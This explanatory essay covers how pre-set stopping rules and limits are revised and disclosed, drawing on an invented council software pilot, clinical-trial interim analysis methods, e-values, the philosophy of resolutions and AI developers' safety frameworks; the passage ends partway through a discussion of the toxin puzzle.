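# Revising Stopping Rules and Limits Set in Advance, and How the Revisions Are Recorded

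## What is a stopping rule set in advance, and which parts of it can change?

A stopping rule is a condition that an organisation sets in advance, together with what it will stop, pause or withhold if the condition is met. For example, doctors running a trial may decide before the first patient enrols how many injuries would end it, and a bank may decide how much a trader can lose before having to sell. A limit is a value or state that nobody may pass without first taking a stated action, such as adding a safeguard. Organisations commonly set such rules and also change them, sometimes for good reasons and with public notice, sometimes for poor reasons, and sometimes without mentioning the change.

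In an invented example, a city council buys software to decide housing-benefit claims and pilots it on real claimants. Before the pilot starts, the council publishes a stopping rule. After six months, the council's auditors will draw 400 decided claims at random and rework each one by hand. If more than 5% of the decisions are wrong, the council will end the pilot and return to the old procedure. The head of audit declares the result, and only a vote of the full council can change the rule. When the six months are up, the auditors find 26 wrong decisions out of 400, or 6.5%, so under the rule the council must end the pilot.

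### Why decide beforehand

The council wrote the rule before launch, when nobody knew whether they would like the results. If it had waited until month six to decide whether to stop, it would already have spent the money, retrained the staff and told the local paper how well things were going. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, a psychology paper, lists factors that can keep people investing in a failing venture, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment: overconfidence, money already spent, the embarrassment of admitting failure, organisational politics and the need to justify oneself.

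Other people also need a stopping rule they can rely on. A councillor who disliked the software may have voted for the pilot because of the 5% figure, and claimants may have put up with it for the same reason. Publishing the figure makes it harder to ignore, because publicly stated stopping points, unlike private resolutions, bring political pressure to abandon a failing project.

Setting a rule in advance also lets people who disagree about how likely a danger is agree on what to do if it appears. Holden Karnofsky makes this point about AI developers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An enthusiast who expects the software to get 2% of claims wrong and a sceptic who expects 10% can both sign a rule that ends the pilot at 5%, because each expects the results to prove them right.

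Even so, the council can still ignore or rewrite the rule, which is only a paragraph that it wrote and published itself. Ulysses, by contrast, had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens, and the ropes held him no matter what he shouted.

### Where such rules turn up

Stopping rules are most developed in clinical trials. Researchers often do an interim analysis, which is a look at the results before the trial's planned end, and an independent data monitoring committee may review the results and advise whether to continue. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, investigators may stop a trial early for benefit, for harm, or for futility, which means the trial has little chance of showing an important effect even if it runs to the end.

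Researchers in psychology and several other fields preregister their studies by depositing a dated plan before they know the results. The plan may state when they will stop collecting data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Preregistration plan not prison*, the aim is to help readers and the researchers themselves distinguish what a study was designed to test from what turned up along the way.

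Engineers set limits on load, temperature or wear beyond which a machine should not run. When an organisation wants to run it anyway, someone with authority may sign a waiver, a recorded permission to proceed in that one case. Banks and funds cap the size of a trader's position, or the loss a trader may run up before closing it. Banks often use a model of possible losses to calculate the figure they compare with the cap, so they can change the figure by changing the model.

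The most recent use of stopping rules is in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve developers with such a policy. Nine of them set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

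### The parts of a rule, and how each can save the pilot

The 5% is the threshold, and raising it to 8% would let the pilot continue. People usually think of this change first, and it is also the easiest to catch, because anyone who kept the old notice can compare the two numbers.

The measure leaves far more room for change. It is the test, model or judgement used to decide whether the rate has reached the threshold, in this case the auditors' recalculation of 400 claims. If eight of the 26 errors come to less than £5 a week and the auditors stop counting errors that small, 18 remain and the rate falls to 4.5%, below the unchanged threshold of 5%. The auditors could also draw their sample only from single tenants, whose claims are simple. But there can be legitimate reasons to change a measure. If the software's true error rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 400 would contain 26 or more errors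 about one time in ten by chance alone. A council may therefore have a good reason to want a larger sample, although asking for one only after a bad result creates a statistical problem of its own.

The consequence, meaning what must happen once the rate passes the threshold, can also change. Replacing "will end the pilot" with "will review the pilot" changes only one word, but the review could continue for as long as the software is in use. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of AI developers' frameworks and ranked their verbs by strength, with "must" and "will" at the top, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". On that scale, a move from "will end" to "may end" is a material change, one that alters what the commitment requires.

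Trials differ in what happens when a limit is crossed. In *Repurposing Probenecid for the Treatment of Heart Failure (Re-Prosper-HF)*, the investigators plan to halt the trial if adverse events in the two groups differ by more than 20% in absolute terms, and then to discuss with a safety board whether finishing it is worth the risk. *Protocol: dexmedetomidine on myocardial injury after noncardiac surgery*, which describes a study of a sedative, requires the study to stop after a single death related to the drug and to get new approval from the ethics committee before restarting.

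A deadline can change while the 6.5% stays the same. If the council gives the software nine months instead of six, on the grounds that staff are still learning, nobody has to defend the result. Some deadlines can also move without any change to the plan. The heart-failure investigators scheduled their interim analysis for when they have recruited half their patients, so slow recruitment delays it.

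It matters who applies a stopping rule, because most rules contain at least one word that somebody has to interpret. In the sedative trial the word is "related", so someone must judge whether the drug had anything to do with a death. The decision to terminate belongs to the principal investigator, the person running the study. The council's head of audit has no stake in the software, but if the pilot's manager did the job instead, borderline claims might start to look correct. In experiments with senior executives, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that bringing in a new decision-maker when the choice was made was among the most effective remedies they tried. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a 34-item checklist for trial plans, want investigators to state who will see the interim results and who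 makes the final decision to stop the trial.

The last part is the amendment clause, which sets how the other parts may change. If the council replaces "a vote of the full council" with "the manager may update this rule as needed", no number in the rule changes that day, but every other part becomes easier to change.

All twelve AI developers in the METR survey wrote something about updating their frameworks, but the clauses have little in common. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic needed its board's approval for a change and had to consult a separate trust. It also promised to publish the new text before it took effect and to list the differences between versions in a changelog. Magic, which builds coding models, gave a direction for possible changes. It reserved the option of raising its threshold over time, with board approval and advice from outside experts. Naver,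 the South Korean internet company, wrote only that it would keep its framework continuously updated.

Other lists of parts are possible. Zhu also counts a change as material when it alters a commitment's scope or how much the developer will disclose. In the pilot, the council could narrow the rule's scope by exempting claims from one district. It could also reduce disclosure by keeping the rule intact but no longer publishing the error rate, and then nobody outside could tell whether the rule had ever applied.

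### Open revision and silent drift

In an open revision, the owner of a rule announces the change, lists each part that changed, dates the change and gives a reason. Silent drift occurs when what a rule requires in practice changes without its owner identifying the change, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

Many real notices fall between open and silent revision. Claimants who read "We have refined how we count errors" learn that the measure changed, but not what the council stopped counting or whether the change helps the pilot pass. Zhu calls this kind of change partially announced and reports every rate twice, once counting such changes as silent and once not. It is not open revision by the definition above, because nobody has identified the item that changed.

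Drift doesn't always change the rule's text. If the council quietly replaces "will end" with "may end" on its website, anyone with a saved copy can find the change. But if the auditors stop counting small errors, the published rule stays the same, so comparing versions won't reveal the drift.

### Justified is one question, disclosed is another

Whether a change was announced doesn't determine whether it was justified, though people who discover an unannounced change tend to treat it as bad, and people who announce a change tend to feel that they have defended it. *Comparing dream to reality*, which checked published psychology studies against their preregistered plans, states that a departure from the plan doesn't prove that researchers bent the analysis to suit themselves, and that sticking to a flawed plan would be bad statistical judgement. Readers still need to hear about every departure.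 *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* adds that some departures make a test more severe, meaning harder for a false claim to pass, and others make it less severe.

The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* deals with the opposite mistake of letting researchers depart from a plan as much as they like, as long as they declare it afterwards. A plan used this way would not limit what they do.

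So there are four combinations. Here they are for the pilot, starting each time from the 26 errors.

| | The council discloses the change | The council does not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is justified** | The auditors discover that they used last year's rent table. They redo all 400 claims with the right one and find 18 errors. The council publishes a dated notice with the mistake, the correction and both figures. | The auditors make the same correction. The council publishes "4.5%" and nothing more. |
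| **The change is not justified** | The council announces that errors under £5 a week no longer count, because it has spent too much to stop now. It publishes both figures. | The pilot's manager tells the auditors to leave out errors under £5 a week. The council publishes "4.5%" and nothing more. |

In both cells of the right-hand column, the public sees a pilot with a 4.5% error rate and a 5% rule. The careful council and the evasive one have left the same record, and the careful council has given up its only way to show the difference.

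The change is justified partly because the auditors redid all 400 claims. If they had rechecked only the 26 failures, they could have lowered the count but never raised it, and the wrong rent table may well have hidden errors among the 374 claims that passed. An outsider can ask about this only if the council has published what the auditors did.

Zhu uses "silence" to describe the record of a change, and explicitly makes no claim about motive. A wish to hide bad news cannot be the whole explanation for silence, because AI developers also failed to identify, or mentioned only vaguely, many changes that made their commitments stricter. This was true of 28 of the 54 such changes for which they had published some account of the revision. They were silent about weakenings even more often, so the direction of a change does seem to matter.

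A more ordinary explanation is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, which means that in an organisation of specialists, nobody sees all of the organisation's departures from its own rules. Zhu draws on Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the council's case, the auditors correct their instructions, and the press officer who writes the public notice never hears of it. Someone who later finds the gap would need minutes, emails or a witness to show that anyone meant to deceive.

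## What goes wrong when a stopping rule is changed after results have been seen?

Suppose the software in the council's pilot gets 6.5% of claims wrong, so it should fail the 5% threshold. A random sample of 400 claims still has about a 13% chance of containing 20 errors or fewer, which would let the software pass by luck. If the council allows itself a second sample of 400 whenever the first one fails, the chance of a lucky pass rises to about 24%. The rule becomes easier to pass even though the auditors count honestly both times and the threshold stays the same, because the council takes another sample only when the first result is a fail.

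Statisticians have studied this problem most closely in experiments, where they worry about type I errors, in which a researcher concludes that there is an effect when there is none.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, researchers divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance, and call the result z. If the drug does nothing, z is above 1.96 or below -1.96 in about 5% of trials. Researchers who count any such result as a finding therefore accept a type I error rate of 5%. They often describe this test as requiring a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing.

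The 5% type I error rate holds only for a single test at a time fixed beforehand. The value of z fluctuates as patients join the trial, so a researcher who checks it repeatedly and stops at the first value beyond 1.96 has several chances to get a significant result by luck. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe demonstrated this in 1969. According to the University of Washington's course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023), the type I error rate of a nominal 5% test is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate reaches 100%, which means the researcher will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

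Two looks don't quite double the error rate, because the second look includes all the data from the first and the two results tend to agree. The error rate rises as the first look's share of the final data shrinks. If the first look comes after 10 observations and the second after 10,000, the two tests are almost independent and the error rate is close to 9.75%.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both groups had the same 30% chance of success. With 142 participants in each group, the difference was not significant. With 143 it was, at 29 successes against 45 and a p-value of 0.042, so a team that stopped there would have announced a treatment effect. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups had grown so much that the p-value was 0.212.

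Psychologists rarely wrote formal plans for looking at their data, and many thought a quick look did no harm. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) tested that belief on 15,000 simulated experiments in which no effect existed. If a researcher tests 20 observations in each of two groups, then adds 10 more per group and tests again when the first result isn't significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7.7%. A researcher who starts with 10 per group and tests after adding each new observation per group, up to a maximum of 50, gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. If the same researcher tests only after every 20 new observations per group, the rate is still 12.7%.

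"False-Positive Psychology" reports real experiments that took liberties such as flexible stopping. One found a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. To prevent flexible stopping, the paper recommends that researchers should decide when they will stop collecting data before they start, and report that rule in the article. The rule can be arbitrary, such as collecting as much data as possible before the end of the semester.

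Companies that test two versions of a web page on live visitors can check the results after every click. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated this continuous monitoring and found type I error rates more than double the nominal level within 10,000 observations.

An extra look at the data inflates type I error only if it gives the trial another chance to stop and declare success. Ciolino and colleagues point out that a look which can only end a trial for futility adds no false positives, although it does make the trial more likely to miss a real effect. The harm from a late change therefore depends on whether it lets the team stop for success or only for futility.

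Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of an effect. The Washington slides explain this with a trial that has one look at the halfway point. If the first-half estimate is very large, the researchers stop and report it. Otherwise they continue and report the average of the two halves. The reported effect is too big on average, because a first half that is very high by chance is reported alone, while one that is low by chance is averaged with the second half. This happens even when the researchers planned the look and adjusted their threshold for it.

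### Paying for the looks in advance

Researchers often need to look at results before a trial ends, since if a drug is clearly saving lives, people should know before the last patient has enrolled. They can keep the overall error rate at 5% by setting a stricter threshold at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson calculated one such threshold. With ten looks, a p-value threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall error rate at 5%. McPherson also wanted researchers to write the number and timing of the looks into the protocol.

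Stuart Pocock's 1977 method applies the same idea to z. The researchers choose the number of looks, space them equally, and use one raised threshold throughout, which for five looks is 2.413 instead of 1.96. The drawback is that a five-look trial can run its full course, finish with z = 2.2, and fail, though it would have succeeded if nobody had looked early. Pocock later advised against using the method.

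Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a sloping boundary in 1979. The threshold at look number i is a constant divided by the square root of i. For five looks the constant is 4.562, so the threshold falls from 4.562 at the first look to 2.040 at the last. The first threshold is almost impossible to reach, and researchers can stop early only for an overwhelming result. The earlier looks raise the final threshold only slightly above the ordinary 1.96.

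Both methods assume that the looks happen on schedule. In practice a committee meets when its members are free, and patients arrive faster or slower than anyone predicted. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 by fixing a budget instead of a list of thresholds. Before the trial, the researchers choose a function giving the total type I error they may have used up by the time a fraction t of the data is in. The function starts at zero and ends at the full allowance. The most popular choice, for a one-sided test at 2.5% (one that counts only results in the drug's favour), is

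A(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. It behaves much like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. A second function, 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t), behaves much like Pocock's. The table shows both original boundaries for five equally spaced looks, with the share of the 2.5% budget that each matching function releases.

| Look | Data collected | Pocock threshold for z | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for z | Error used so far, Pocock-type function | Error used so far, O'Brien-Fleming-type function |
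|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.74% | 0.00005% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 3.226 | 1.31% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 2.634 | 1.77% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 2.281 | 2.16% | 1.22% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 2.040 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The University of Washington slides work through a trial that will end after 200 deaths, in which the researchers don't have to predict how many deaths will have occurred by each interim look. The first look comes at the 58th death, so t = 0.29 and the formula allows about 0.003% of error, which gives a threshold of z = 4.00. The second look comes at the 110th death, where t = 0.55 and the total error allowed is 0.25%. The researchers find the threshold that makes the chance of crossing at either of the first two looks equal to 0.25%, which is 2.81. At the end, they do the same calculation across all three looks with a total of 2.5% and get 1.97.

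This freedom holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results, a condition that is easy to break. If the committee sees z = 2.7 against a threshold of 2.81 and therefore calls another meeting for the following week, the formula no longer guarantees the 2.5%. The method allows extra meetings, so someone reading the minutes could identify the problem only by knowing why this one was called.

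Planned interim looks add few patients to a trial if the boundary is well chosen. In one example on the slides, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients per group. Four looks raise that to 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-type spending and to 195 with Pocock-type spending. Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of patients enrolled. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke, which planned to enroll 690 patients, with looks at 25%, 50% and 75%. The threshold for stopping at the first look was a one-sided p-value of 0.0125. The p-value was 0.004, and the investigators stopped enrolling.

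### Changing the plan midway

All of this applies to planned looks at the data, but looks are often unplanned. Recruitment stalls, or another team publishes a surprising result, and the researchers want to change a plan that doesn't cover the situation.

Some unplanned changes do little statistical harm because nobody has yet compared the groups. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* describes a trial of the drug raloxifene whose investigators widened the main outcome to include acute coronary syndromes because they saw fewer heart attacks and deaths than expected. A low total across both groups doesn't reveal which group is doing better, so it is little help to anyone trying to bias the result. An outsider needs to know what the investigators had seen when they made the change. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting checklist for trials, therefore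 asks authors to state whether they made unplanned changes after gaining access to key trial information.

An ordinary analysis is inadequate once investigators have seen how the treatment groups compare. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes guidelines for drug regulators, warns in its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) that changing a trial's sample size based on its interim effect can more than double the type I error if the analysis ignores the change. The draft covers only changes that researchers planned in advance.

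*A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (Müller and Schäfer, 2004) describes a method for making unplanned changes in the middle of a trial, such as altering the remaining sample size or adding an interim analysis at which the trial could stop early. Researchers first calculate the conditional error, which is the chance that the original plan would still end in a false positive, given the data so far. They may then replace the rest of the plan with any other whose chance of a false positive, given the same data, is no higher.

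This works because the trial's 2.5% error rate, as calculated before the trial starts, is the average of the conditional errors over every interim result that chance might produce. If the researchers never exceed the conditional error for the result they actually get, the average can't exceed 2.5%.

Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Power and Friends*, give the formula for a simple trial. If c is the final threshold, τ the fraction of data already collected and z the interim result, and the treatment has no effect, then

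conditional error = 1 − Φ((c − √τ × z) / √(1 − τ))

In a one-sided 2.5% test, c = 1.96. If z = 1.0 halfway through, the fraction is (1.96 − 0.707) / 0.707, or 1.77, where 0.707 is the square root of one half. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.77 about 3.8% of the time, so the researchers can allow a 3.8% chance of a false positive in the rest of the trial. This is more than the original 2.5% because the data so far favour the drug, and a useless drug that has reached z = 1.0 by luck is more likely than it was at the start to finish above c. The allowable chance would have been only 0.3% with z = 0 at halfway, and 22% with z = 2.0.

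Suppose a trial was planned for 200 patients, 100 have finished, and the investigators now want 300 more instead of 100. If they keep the final threshold at 1.96, a useless drug has a 4.6% chance of crossing it from this point, which exceeds the 3.8% allowed. Raising the threshold to 2.04 brings the chance back to 3.8%. They could also split the 3.8% between several new looks, as Lan and DeMets split the original error allowance.

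Investigators have to specify the new plan only for the interim result that occurred, as Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. They don't have to explain what they would have done if z had been 0.4 or 1.7, so they can use the principle when something unexpected happens. The protocol of a German trial on when to start dialysis, *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, allows investigators to reschedule later looks in this way. Changes require a written amendment, the study committee's agreement and notice to the ethics committees.

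The principle controls only false positives, so a change can satisfy it and still be a bad idea. The published version of *Conditional power and friends* describes a trial whose investigators always use a common rule of thumb to recalculate the sample size at an interim look. Their type I error stays below 2.5%, but their average chance of detecting a real benefit falls from 80% to 66.9%, because the rule often leads them to abandon the trial.

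The calculation also requires the original rule. Every term in the formula except z comes from the plan, which sets the final threshold and determines τ through the intended number of patients. Suppose the results for the 100 patients are in, z is 1.0, and nobody can find the protocol. The allowance is 0.9% if the plan was for 125 patients, 3.8% if it was for 200, and 4.6% if it was for 400. If the original test was at 5% instead of 2.5%, the allowance for a 200-patient trial is 9.2%. An investigator who misremembers the plan, whether by accident or in their own favor, will get the wrong answer, and nobody can correct it from the data. Overwriting the old version of a rule therefore removes the information needed to change it safely, even if everyone is honest.

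### Does the stopping rule matter to the evidence at all?

Many statisticians think that much of this misses the point. To see their argument, suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times, gets nine heads and three tails, and asks whether it favours heads. If the plan was to toss twelve times, a fair coin would give nine or more heads with probability 7.3%, which isn't significant at 5%. If the plan was to keep tossing until the third tail, a fair coin would take twelve or more tosses with probability 3.3%, which is significant. The tosses are identical, so it seems odd that the coin should look more or less fair depending on what the tosser meant to do.

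According to the likelihood principle, the stopping rule shouldn't affect the evidence, which depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the probability of nine heads and three tails is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under both plans, so both give the same evidence. Leonard Savage defended this view, as did James Berger and Robert Wolpert in their monograph on the principle. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) lists two requirements of this kind for a measure of evidence, neither of which p-values meet: it should not depend on why an experiment stopped, or on events that could have happened but didn't.

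Bayesians update a prior probability in the light of the data. For most of them, the stopping rule drops out of the calculation, so changing it does not affect the result. However, *Safe Testing* (2019) points out that some Bayesian tests use a prior that depends on the planned sample size. If a researcher using one of these tests stops early, neither the prior for the planned size nor the prior for the actual size is correct.

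According to the likelihood principle, a researcher who stops early without saying so does not change the evidence, provided that the article reports all the data. The principle does not justify leaving out the first batch or switching to an outcome with more favorable results, because both change the data that readers have to work with.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has made the best-known reply, which she calls error-statistical. On her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. A researcher who is willing to keep testing indefinitely, after every observation, will get a significant result whether or not there is anything to find, so the claim never risked failure. The researcher can also sample until a 95% interval excludes zero, and a Bayesian with a flat prior would take that interval at face value. In *Sequential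 Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name, Anscombe (1963) identifies the assumption on which the whole dispute depends, which is Armitage's view that controlling error probabilities is a primary requirement. Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, gives a practical reason for controlling them, which is to guard against reading too much into limited data.

In Mayo's view, an undisclosed change makes the published figure false. Readers see "p < 0.05" and assume an error rate of 5%, but the rate was 22% for the psychologist who tested after every pair. Readers can't work out the true rate because it depends on the earlier points at which the researcher would have stopped if the result had been significant.

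Both sides have a point, and which one to follow depends partly on the question. Someone deciding what to believe about this coin has good reason to look only at the tosses. A regulator setting policy for thousands of trials, run by companies that profit from positive results, has to consider how often the procedure produces misleading ones. Anyone relying on somebody else's stopping rule is closer to the regulator's position.

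### Evidence that allows for stopping at any time

More recent work offers a way to satisfy much of both demands. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It can be thought of as the result of a bet. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the coin is fair, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. One such bet multiplies the money by 1.5 for each head and by 0.5 for each tail. Nine heads and three tails turn £1 into about £4.80, whichever stopping plan the tosser had in mind.

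If a coin is fair, a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets against its fairness has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, by Ville's inequality. The sceptic can therefore look after every toss, stop at any time or continue past the planned end, and still reject the claim of fairness at £20 with a type I error rate of at most 5%. In this example, four more heads in a row would be enough to reach £20.

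*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that the drawback is a lower chance of detecting a real effect. Brannath and Fischer explain this loss by proving that e-value tests and the midway redesigns of the previous section are formally the same. Dividing the conditional error by the original error rate gives an e-value, which in the worked example is 3.8% over 2.5%, or about 1.5. Researchers who redesign a trial usually plan to use up the whole error allowance by the end. In betting terms, they stake everything on the last round and finish with either a rejection or nothing. Someone who bets more cautiously may not reach the threshold for rejection, but still has money left and can continue with new data.

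Researchers are free to choose when to stop, but not to choose the bet after seeing the toss. Anyone who could do that would double their money every time and turn £1 into £4,096 in twelve tosses. Brannath and Fischer therefore require researchers to specify the first stage before the trial begins, and each later stage before its data arrive. An e-value remains valid after an unannounced change to the stopping time, but not after an unannounced change to the bet, and readers can check which happened only if there is a dated record of the bets. Researchers also can't run an ordinary test, dislike the answer and then pick whichever e-value looks best.

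In the council's pilot, the first 400 claims contained 26 errors. Suppose a second sample of 400 contains 12. If the council publishes "3%" and leaves out the first sample, all three schools will object because it has thrown away data. If it publishes the combined figure of 38 errors in 800, or 4.75%, they will disagree. Savage would accept the combined figure as it stands. Mayo would ask how often bad software passes when the council extends the audit only after a failure. Someone who works with e-values would ask for the betting rule the auditors had written down before they opened the first file.

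## When is it reasonable to revise a limit set in advance?

The software fails its audit with an error rate of 6.5%, above the council's limit of 5%. Someone at the council then finds from the old paper files that the clerks used to get 9% of claims wrong. The councillors had assumed about 3% when they set the limit. If they follow their rule, they will end the pilot and return claimants to a procedure with a higher error rate than the software's.

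In another version of the story, nobody finds anything, but the council has spent a lot of money, the staff have got used to the software, and the supplier promises that next month's update will fix most of the errors. The councillors could have predicted all of this when they wrote the rule, and they wrote it to help them resist this kind of pressure.

Most people would change the rule in the first version and keep it in the second. The reason is hard to state, since the councillors may be equally sincere both times in thinking that the pilot should go on. A rule that they drop whenever they think so will never stop anything, but if they never drop it, they will sometimes do harm they can plainly foresee. Philosophers have studied this problem for people who make plans and resolutions, and economists have studied it for governments that make promises.

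### Leaving a plan alone

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people make plans instead of deciding everything when the time comes. They often lack time to think at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. A plan helps with neither if its owner keeps reopening it, so leaving it alone has to be the default, even when some new information turns up.

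Bratman's example is someone who has decided to go to the theatre. She has to reconsider if she learns that she can't get there, but not if she learns of another reason to go. Cases between these are less clear, such as when she arrives to find that the tickets cost more than she expected, or hears about a string quartet playing nearby. Bratman asks whether she would change her mind if she reconsidered, and whether the improvement would be worth the trouble, including the trouble of changing other plans that depend on the first one. If the quartet would be only slightly better, it is reasonable for her to see the play, even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had not already made a plan.

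People rarely decide case by case whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-run results, including how far others can count on the person who has them. For example, if your friends know that you seldom cancel lunch, they will make more effort to meet you.

A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that someone who follows a rule only because it generally has good results, even when she can see that breaking it would be better this time, seems guilty of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship. Bratman accepts the point. He thinks a person has to reopen a plan when doing so is obviously worth the trouble, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

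The 9% figure makes it obvious that the councillors should think again. In the second version of the story, it may seem just as obvious to the manager who bought the software that the pilot deserves another month. Only Bratman's exception, the "unless" clause, separates the two cases. The manager has a special reason for self-distrust because their career depends on the answer.

### Resolutions and the desires they are meant to defeat

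In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention meant to hold firm against desires its owner expects to have later. He defines weakness of will as revising a resolution unreasonably, in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another looks nicer is fickle rather than weak-willed.

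Holton includes the word "unreasonably" because he doesn't think people should always keep their resolutions. A person might resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and find after one day that the thirst is so much worse than expected that carrying on would be stubborn. It also isn't weak-willed to drop a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise. Holton adds in a footnote that the new conviction must not be a rationalisation set off by the desire the resolution was meant to resist.

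This distinguishes the two versions of the pilot fairly well. The clerks' true error rate undermines a premise of the 5% threshold, while the money and the supplier's promise are pressures the rule was meant to withstand. It also identifies the awkward case, in which an official who wants to save the pilot looks for a false premise and finds one.

Holton's most useful idea for organisations is that reconsidering a resolution and revising it are separate steps. Someone who has made a resolution has a strong reason not to reopen the question when the only prompt is the desire the resolution was meant to defeat. Once the question is open, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. In *Strength of Will*, lecture notes from a course on moral psychology, Holton (2009) gives the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain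 decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the moment comes, because finding the attacker's exact position would take attention that will be needed for other attacks. It is rational for the captain not to stop and calculate the position, even though a single missile would then be enough.

An individual has to rely on habit to control when to reconsider a limit, because someone who is wondering whether to reconsider has already started. A council can adopt a written rule, such as requiring a two-thirds vote before a 5% threshold can go on the agenda.

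Sincerity is a poor guide to whether a reason is good. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) describes Holton's later argument that temptation often works by changing people's judgement. The smoker who gives in has usually come to believe that this cigarette is fine, rather than smoking it against her own judgement. She believes this partly because she expects to smoke it and wants to think well of herself. On Holton's later account, a resolution protects her by pairing her intention not to smoke with a second intention not to reconsider it. Liberman doubts that this helps, because whatever makes the cigarette attractive makes reconsidering equally attractive. If Liberman is right, a council that finds reasons to keep the software will also find reasons to waive its two-thirds vote, so it needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on its own resolve.

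People can also give in to temptation without changing their minds. *How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler 2024) describes a writer who decides to finish part of a paper by noon and spends the morning fetching coffee and reformatting the bibliography, believing all along that the work is under way. Someone else resolves not to check social media during the workday, then decides that checking it over coffee doesn't count. Neither has revised the decision, because its wording left room for interpretation and they used it. Advice not to revise resolutions therefore doesn't help them. An auditor who decides that errors under £5 don't really count is in the same position, and may honestly report that nobody has changed the rule.

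### When the question is already open

Sometimes an organisation can't avoid reconsidering, as when the newspaper has the results of the pilot and the council has to discuss it. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, examines this situation through a diner who has a rule of one glass of wine, because two would ruin an evening's work. Halfway through dinner, the diner thinks it over and really does prefer a second glass, just this once.

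Bratman holds that the diner's rule against a second glass puts the burden of proof on breaking it, provided she has no reason to distrust how the rule was made. A clear present preference normally meets that burden, so the burden alone doesn't justify keeping the rule. But the diner also knows that by the end of the evening she will regret the second glass if she drank it and be glad if she didn't, which gives her grounds to discount what she wants now.

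Bratman leaves open whether the argument extends to the shared policy of a group or institution. It may not extend easily. The diner who regrets the wine is the one who drank it, while the councillors who extend a pilot may have left office by the time anyone regrets the extension, and claimants will feel most of the regret.

The fact that a limit is arbitrary, such as 5% when 5.5% would have been about as good, is a weak reason to move it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a thought experiment by Warren Quinn that shows why. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each delivering slightly more electric current than the last. Every week he can be paid $10,000 to go up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, and eventually he is in agony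 that no amount of money would make up for. He would do well to choose a stopping point and keep to it, even though the next setting up would have served equally well.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that he doesn't need a plan and only has to stop somewhere sensible, just as a person who breaks off from writing a memo to surf the web only has to stop in time to finish it. That may be enough for someone working alone on a memo, but it is less help to a sceptical councillor who agreed to the pilot because of the 5%.

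### Rules that have already done their work

The councillor's vote is more complicated than the diner's case because the council had already received something in return for its rule.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates the problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know that now, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention and get the money.

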